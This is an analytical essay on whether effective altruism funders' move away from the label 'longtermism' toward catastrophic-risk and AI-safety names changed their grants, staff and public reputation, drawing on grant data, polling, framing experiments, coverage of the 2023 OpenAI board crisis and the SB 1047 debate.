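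Programme names are a poor guide to whether money, staff and priorities changed. In January 2023 the Effective Ventures Foundation received $59,344 for a meeting about effective giving. Open Philanthropy's database lists the grant under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, while Good Ventures, which paid for it, lists it under Effective Giving and Careers.

### Recruitment and staff

Good Ventures once used "Longtermism" as a category for grants. Its page *Showing grants tagged "Longtermism"* lists ten grants between August 2021 and August 2023, worth $15.1 million in total. Three grants account for 93% of the money: $7.8 million for Effective Altruism Funds, $4.7 million for ESPR, a summer programme for mathematically talented teenagers, and $1.6 million for the Century Fellowship, which supports people early in their careers. Both programmes supported promising people and left them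 to choose a cause.

By 2024 Open Philanthropy was giving much more specific examples of its recruitment. BlueDot Impact runs online courses on the effects of advanced AI. MATS pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers and trains more than 100 a year. Arcadia Impact organised software engineers to build tests for the British government's AI Security Institute. In 2026 Coefficient Giving recommended BlueDot and 80,000 Hours' material on AI to newcomers, but no introduction to effective altruism. It told would-be founders about Project Tailwind, its new scheme for starting AI safety organisations.

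Funders did change whom they recruit and how, much as Zabel had proposed in 2022. Faster AI progress explains this better than the new name does. A course on AI safety needs teachers and jobs for its graduates, and both were scarcer in 2021. The change was also gradual, since Open Philanthropy had already paid for courses on neural networks in 2021 and still pays for effective altruism groups.

When the recruitment team's programme lost its name in November 2025, Coefficient Giving said the team's members, structure and work stayed the same. That is strong evidence that this second renaming was cosmetic, but it reveals little about the first, in 2023. Coefficient Giving also said the programme had "always" mixed AI projects with work across several risks, but that could be true of a programme that gave most of its money to effective altruism groups one year and to AI courses the next. A breakdown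 of the team's grants by year and purpose would show whether the mix changed.

The leadership changed more than the team beneath it. Berger became sole chief executive in July 2023, when Karnofsky stepped down to work full-time on AI safety. In early 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that Claire Zabel was leaving the recruitment team after more than five years and that her colleague Eli Rose would lead it for the time being. Howie Lempel took over the whole catastrophic risk division on an interim basis. Lempel was a longtime insider who had led Open Philanthropy's first work on catastrophic risks in 2014 and had since run 80,000 Hours and the British arm of Effective Ventures.

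A year later Emily Oehlsen took over responsibility for AI as well as biosecurity. She had previously led the global health side, which judged grants by their effect on health and wellbeing, whereas Karnofsky's staff had judged AI grants by their effect on the far future. Coefficient Giving hasn't said whether the standard changed when she took over, and her appointment may reflect her ability more than a change in philosophy.

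Several of the people most closely associated with longtermism at Open Philanthropy turned to the most imminent risks, which they could do without giving up longtermism. Besides Karnofsky, they included Ajeya Cotra, who stopped managing technical safety grants in 2024 to track AI capabilities and plan for the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within a few years. Zabel started a team with a similar purpose in 2025.

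### Work that only longtermists would fund

In July 2024 Young (2024) started a forum thread, *In the last 2 years, what surprising ideas has EA championed*, asking how the movement had changed. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, answered that longtermism "feels very antiquated now" and that many people who had worked on it had moved to pandemics and AI. Sarah Levin thought these were changes in funding and tactics, and that few of the ideas were new. A third member said longtermism was dead, at least as a public justification. Jamie Harris asked what that meant, since longtermism still seemed to him to influence decisions within AI and biosecurity and to be essential to work on s-risks. These were impressions, but grants and closures show some of the same changes.

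Good Ventures' longtermist category shrank quickly. Only four of its ten grants came after the FTX collapse, and they totaled $334,000. The largest, $234,000 in December 2022, funded a magazine about longtermism, so Good Ventures was still willing to promote the idea by name a month after the collapse. The category's last grant, in August 2023, went to a university course on aligning AI with people, which a donor with no interest in the far future could also have funded. Good Ventures may have kept funding similar work under other headings.

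Two of the ten grants were for the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Nick Bostrom and his colleagues developed much of the thinking behind longtermism. Its closure in April 2024 was a serious loss for research that other AI safety funders had little reason to replace. But the university's philosophy faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew its staff's contracts. The dispute started before *What We Owe the Future* came out, so neither FTX nor the change of vocabulary can have caused it. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where philosophers and economists compared the importance of different causes, has closed too. Both closures reduced the amount of longtermist research, whatever caused them.

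Other organisations continued but changed their focus. The Forethought Foundation used to support graduate students in economics and philosophy who were interested in global priorities. Its successor, Forethought, concentrates on the transition to very advanced AI. Its essays on better futures are still among the most longtermist work anywhere, so its topic narrowed but its longtermist reasons stayed the same. In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It thought AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, might come by 2030. As late as September 2024, Harris still described longtermism as central to the organisation's advice on choosing a cause. Faster AI progress is the most likely explanation for both organisations' changes.

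Patient philanthropy, which sets aside money for future centuries, survived at a small scale. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, counts contributions to its Patient Philanthropy Fund among the $10.8 million that its catastrophic risk programme received in 2025, but doesn't give the fund's share. This is a good example of longtermist work continuing under a label that doesn't describe it.

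Work on digital minds lost its biggest potential donor in 2024, when Good Ventures stopped funding several smaller areas, including digital minds and the welfare of invertebrates and wild animals. Moskovitz cited the demands on his attention as well as public criticism. Of all the changes, this is the one where a donor's reputation most plausibly affected what work got done. But the FTX scandal was at most a distant cause, and dropping the word "longtermism" does not explain the decision, since animal welfare projects that had nothing to do with longtermism lost money too.

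By 2025 Longview had a Digital Sentience Fund for large donors. Zach Freitas-Groff, who manages it, told the forum that he wanted to make "the long-term future go well" if humanity avoids an AI takeover, through work connected with the wellbeing of AI systems. By his rough estimate, half of the money he had recently advised on went to building up the field, about 40% to research, and a little over 10% to work with AI companies. This is longtermist grantmaking, though it isn't called that, and Longview describes it openly. Barnes would have expected people using the new vocabulary to neglect the wellbeing of AI systems.

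Zach Stein-Perlman, a forum member, doubted that the money would serve its purpose. He expected most recruits to study whether today's AI systems are conscious and how to treat them better in the short term, and he thought few ever considered what kinds of minds might one day spread through space. He therefore saw roughly no value in broad recruitment. Derek Shiller, another commenter, found the distinction between these topics odd. He argued that society will decide through politics which minds to create in large numbers, and that the best preparation is to build a community with a reputation for good research on current AI systems.

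## Whether outsiders accepted the separation

Most Americans have never heard of longtermism, so they never associated it with AI safety. The journalists, campaigners and lobbyists who follow AI knew more, and many of them kept linking AI safety to effective altruism after funders changed their vocabulary.

### What the American public had heard of

Between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities asked about 5,600 American adults which terms on a list they had heard of. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) reports that 5% claimed to know "longtermism", while 8% claimed to know "globally neutral advocacy", a phrase the researchers had made up to catch respondents who tick anything that sounds plausible. Between 1% and 2% said they had heard of MacAskill, about as many as recognised an invented name. By this measure, the 2022 publicity campaign had almost no effect on the general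 public's awareness two and a half years later.

Effective altruism was only slightly better known. In the same survey, 12% claimed to have heard of it, but after asking people to explain it, the researchers estimated that 1–2% of adults knew what it was, or about 1% on a stricter reading. Rethink Priorities had found much the same in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, which checked a YouGov poll with a far higher figure and lowered the estimate to 3%, or about 1% on the strict reading. Its own polls between May 2022 and October 2023 showed no dramatic rise, although small changes are hard to detect when so few people know a term. So neither the book nor the FTX scandal seems to have made the movement widely known.

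In early 2025, 16% of adults had heard of FTX and 20% had heard of Bankman-Fried, both slightly lower than the year before. At least eight times as many people had heard of FTX as could explain effective altruism, and most of those who remember the scandal probably remember it as a cryptocurrency fraud and don't connect it with any philosophy.

The scandal does seem to matter among the few who know the movement. Those who had also heard of FTX rated effective altruism 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. Jamie Elsey, who did the analysis, warned against concluding that the movement's present admirers would turn against it if they learned about FTX. Some of the critics may have heard of effective altruism only because of the fraud. Even so, 65–70% of the people who knew the movement viewed it favourably, and 20–28% unfavourably. Opinion was less favourable in the first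 survey in the series, which Rethink Priorities ran with 4,890 adults in the summer of 2024. *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024) reported that 51% of those who met the strict test viewed the movement positively and 38% negatively. So few people met the test in either year that the difference may be chance.

Rethink Priorities also gave people who had never heard of effective altruism a short description of it that mentioned global poverty, factory farming and "risks to the long term future, such as artificial intelligence". Of these people, 57% responded positively and 7% negatively. Among Republicans, 50% responded positively, compared with 67% of Democrats, and Republicans' opinion had fallen more than most other groups' since 2024.

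These averages understate the problem for a funder that recruits researchers or advises officials. Awareness was highest among people aged 25 to 45, people with high incomes and graduates of leading universities, the groups from which AI safety organisations most want to hire. A reputation that few people in the country know about could still put off a significant share of applicants.

### Tests of "longtermism" against "catastrophic risk"

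Rethink Priorities has since run the comparison that David Moss found missing in 2023. In its proposal, *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, it complained that the long argument over names had rested largely on speculation. Donors on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, paid for part of the work, and Open Philanthropy added more money after seeing the proposal there. Rethink Priorities published the results in 2024 as *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*. Open Philanthropy had already chosen its new team names when it helped fund the work, and had been using them for about a year by the time the results came out.

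In one experiment, about 2,100 American adults rated nine ideas on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". A third of them saw only the names, a third saw only short descriptions, and the rest saw both. Longtermism did badly in all three groups. People picked it most often as their least favourite idea and least often as their favourite. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did well when people saw only the names, just behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving". "Existential security", the name that Rethink Priorities had given its own team in 2023, did rather poorly.

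A second experiment, with about 1,200 British adults, compared broad ideas with particular causes. Respondents saw each name with its description. The last column shows how many people Rethink Priorities would expect to rate AI safety above the other idea.

| Idea | Average rating out of 7 | Would rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
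| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

When asked which subject they would like to learn more about, the British respondents ranked catastrophic risk first, AI safety a close second and longtermism last. A group trying to interest newcomers in AI safety would therefore attract fewer of them by introducing it as longtermism, but not by introducing it as catastrophic risk.

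Longtermism's average rating of 4.75 was still above the middle of the scale, so the typical respondent mildly liked it, though less than all the other ideas. Each person also rated several ideas side by side, which encourages comparison. Someone who saw the word on its own might have reacted differently, and the researchers said that a test of real interest would show each person only one name.

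The descriptions may explain part of the gap. The American respondents read that catastrophic risk reduction dealt with pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology, all things people already fear. For longtermism, they read a moral claim about a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". This is essentially MacAskill's milder definition, which he had expected the public to find attractive. Respondents did not reject longtermism, but it was the least popular option.

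Rethink Priorities warned readers not to rely too heavily on pilot studies. It had tested names and one-sentence descriptions, and a well-made longtermist argument might do better than either. It also said in a footnote that campaigners should not use such tests to disguise what they believe.

The results do suggest that the change of name was good publicity, whatever its motive. It is less clear whether anyone could have known this in 2023. In a comment on Scott Alexander's *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, one reader cited earlier tests by Rethink Priorities in which messages about longtermism and about existential risk were about equally popular with educated members of the public. Among the terms for risk, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" had done clearly better than "existential risk". Anyone who knew of those tests had a reason to choose "global catastrophic risks"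 as a name, but little reason to drop "longtermism".

Before publishing its results, Rethink Priorities posted six questions about them on Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts. The bettors got four wrong. Their mistakes included giving a 67% chance that the British public would prefer effective altruism to catastrophic risk reduction, and a 72% chance that it would prefer effective giving to AI safety. They correctly expected longtermism to lose to existential risk reduction.

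In a third experiment, about 1,400 Americans saw the movement's causes described in moderate or more provocative terms. For AI, the moderate version was about making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", and the provocative version was about threats that could cause human extinction. Provocative versions generally did worse, though the wording made no apparent difference for pandemics and climate change. Protecting AI systems that might be conscious was among the least popular causes in either version. It also drew the most neutral answers, so many people may not have thought about it. Still, the result gives organisations that work on digital minds their own reason to leave the subject out of their introductions.

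The public also responds weakly to Nanda and Alexander's alternative of telling people that AI might kill them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which might move them to act. Messages about jobs and children were the most effective, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests possible reasons for this: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction to anything in their own lives.

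This does not refute Nanda, who was writing about how to interest people who might make AI safety their career. A message that bores most people can still attract a few future researchers. But this does mean that dropping longtermism removed only one of the ideas the public finds remote.

### The OpenAI board crisis

Outsiders had their best chance to notice the new vocabulary at a bad time. On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. When Barnes listed the movement's new names on its forum ten days later, the press had been explaining the dismissal in terms of effective altruism.

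Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared Altman's fall with Bankman-Fried's almost exactly a year earlier. He thought the common element was effective altruism, and that at FTX its high-minded language had covered for a theft. He noted that two OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the movement, but admitted that its part in the crisis was hard to measure. He also quoted Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who suspected an "EA, decel, AI safety coup" ("decel" is an insult for people who want to slow technology down). Armstrong grouped effective altruism with AI safety as if they were the same faction.

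Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) calls the affair the movement's second major crisis in a year and describes the entire field of AI safety as "interwoven with effective altruism". Some of the evidence for the connection was solid. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the think tank that employed her. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the field's largest donors, told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", thereby accepting the critics' description of the board as EA-motivated.

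OpenAI had tried to draw the same distinction as funders. In September 2023 it told a journalist that none of its directors were effective altruists and that their dealings with the movement had mostly concerned AI safety. Semafor quoted this statement and presented it as contrary to the facts. Its reporters counted working on AI safety with the movement's organisations as a tie to the movement in itself.

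*Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, from the newsletter Obsolete, replied to Semafor. It agreed that Toner and McCauley had deep ties to effective altruism and that OpenAI's denial was false. But Semafor had also counted Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, largely because he had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's company. The writer found no mention of D'Angelo on the movement's forum, where Toner's name appeared 87 times. Semafor had described the fourth director, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, as generally sympathetic to the movement's views on AI. The writer pointed out that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking would qualify by that standard too, since both worried about superintelligent machines. Half of the directors who voted to remove Altman had co-founded companies worth billions, which makes it hard to blame the clumsy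 dismissal on the inexperience of effective altruists.

The reply also noted that the article mentioned Bankman-Fried without disclosing that he had once been Semafor's largest outside investor, providing $10 million of the $25 million it raised before its launch.

The reply is right about D'Angelo and Sutskever, and its point about Turing applies beyond the board. If anyone who fears extinction from AI counts as an effective altruist, no choice of words could separate AI safety from effective altruism. Other commentators drew the connection anyway. *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, traces the board's concern with safety to the movement's "outsized influence" in Silicon Valley. The technology newsletter Platformer reminded readers in *OpenAI's alignment problem* that the movement's reputation had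 collapsed the year before.

Neither Roberts nor Semafor used the word "longtermism", which funders had spent the year removing from their names. They used "effective altruism", a term that most of those funders had kept.

### Critics of the AI industry

Academic critics attacked longtermism by name. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, lost her job as co-lead of Google's ethical AI team in 2020 after refusing to take her name off a paper about the dangers of language models. According to TIME's *Timnit Gebru*, she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In late 2022 she published a Wired op-ed titled "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page that collects this work, still lists the op-ed for readers who want to know about the movement's role.

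In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres extended their criticism to seven schools of thought, which they called TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these motivate the drive to build artificial general intelligence, that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that the people involved use the language of "safety" to "evade accountability". At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that they used the acronym because listing every connection between people and these schools would have made the paper unmanageable. Nick Bostrom, for example, helped to found longtermism, had close ties to the rationalists, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

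The overlap among founders is real, but it is weak evidence about the views of people who joined later. A non-longtermist researcher like Vanessa does not acquire Bostrom's opinions by working on a problem he wrote about. The bundle also groups people who want to slow AI down with people who want to speed it up. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* describes a billionaire in the second group who happily adopted the label, and the view that anybody who slows AI has "the blood of future generations on their hands". Appeals to future people remained part of the argument about AI after safety funders stopped making them, because some of the funders' opponents make them too.

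Alice Crary, who attacked longtermism in 2023, now argues in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (2026) that effective altruism grew out of discussions about the risks of advanced AI and owed its skill at raising money to its AI connections. She notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before Ord and MacAskill named their movement. Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006, and Bostrom's institute had been concerned with the risks of advanced AI since it opened in 2005.

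Her history would also help the people she criticises. If Bostrom and Yudkowsky were worrying about AI more than a decade before MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism", the field could do without the word, much as Alexander and Zabel argued. Her history is less useful to anyone who wants to separate AI safety from effective altruism, because on her account the two began among the same few people.

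European campaigners still link AI safety to longtermism, but in a milder form. AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, published the position paper *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* in 2025. The group takes long-term risks seriously but objects to giving superintelligence most of the attention while existing systems already need regulating. It still introduces the subject through longtermism and effective altruism, two years after the main funders stopped using the word "longtermism" for their AI work. It defines longtermism as the idea that far-future effects should "dominate decision-making relative to present concerns", for example that reducing the chance of extinction matters more than building a hospital. The group is therefore criticising a stronger claim than the one MacAskill defended in his book.

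### Lawmakers and SB 1047

In American politics, opponents of AI safety used its connection with longtermism against it. In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, co-sponsored it through a lobbying arm. The centre was best known for a one-sentence statement of May 2023, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

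The statement gives no reason why extinction would be bad, so longtermists and people who care only about the present generation could both sign it. This is close to what Nanda recommended the year before, and the wide range of signatories suggests that the approach worked on experts.

The statement did not protect the centre from its opponents. The newsletter From the New World, written by an opponent of SB 1047, reprints an article from the magazine *Reason* that quotes the statement and calls the centre "Open Philanthropy-funded". The article describes the whole movement as backed by "billionaires like Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz", almost two years after FTX stopped funding anything. An article on the website Pirate Wires puts Open Philanthropy's grants to the centre at nearly $10 million. It adds that the groups advising politicians on AI after ChatGPT's release had "nonpartisan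 and official-sounding names" but got most of their staff and money from effective altruists.

The Pirate Wires article implies that lawmakers at first accepted AI safety groups without knowing that the groups had separated themselves from longtermism. Lawmakers were in a hurry to do something about AI and, according to the article, turned to these groups because no one else had come to them. Opponents then set out to tell lawmakers who funded the groups. The article claims that the groups' advice lost influence in Washington once the Senate began hearing from universities, unions and technology companies in the autumn of 2023. The account is partisan, and the same hearings included Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns about the danger from AI.

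These attacks are about money and predictions of doom, and they hardly mention longtermism. A group that had never used the word would have been just as open to them if it took Moskovitz's money. The opponents also treated any change in how supporters made their case as a sign of bad faith. When backers of SB 1047 began to talk about bioterrorism and national security, the newsletter From the New World called it reframing, and defined AI safety as "the fusion of Effective Altruism and pre-existing political interests to control AI". The backers' concern about biological attacks may have been sincere, but MIRI had given the newsletter some grounds for suspicion. It wrote that many people at other organisations agreed with its bleak view and "in public, they say the watered-down version of the message".

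Some people inside the movement thought the attacks had done damage. In a December 2024 update, the forum writer JWS (2023) described the social network X as a place where effective altruists were "attacked from all directions", and worried that AI safety had its own "legitimacy problem". Earlier that year, after the movement's London conference, JWS had reported discomfort among attendees about how much recruitment money went to "longtermism" and AI safety. Open Philanthropy's recruitment team had dropped the word "longtermism" at least eight months before the conference, but members of the movement were still using it together with "AI safety".
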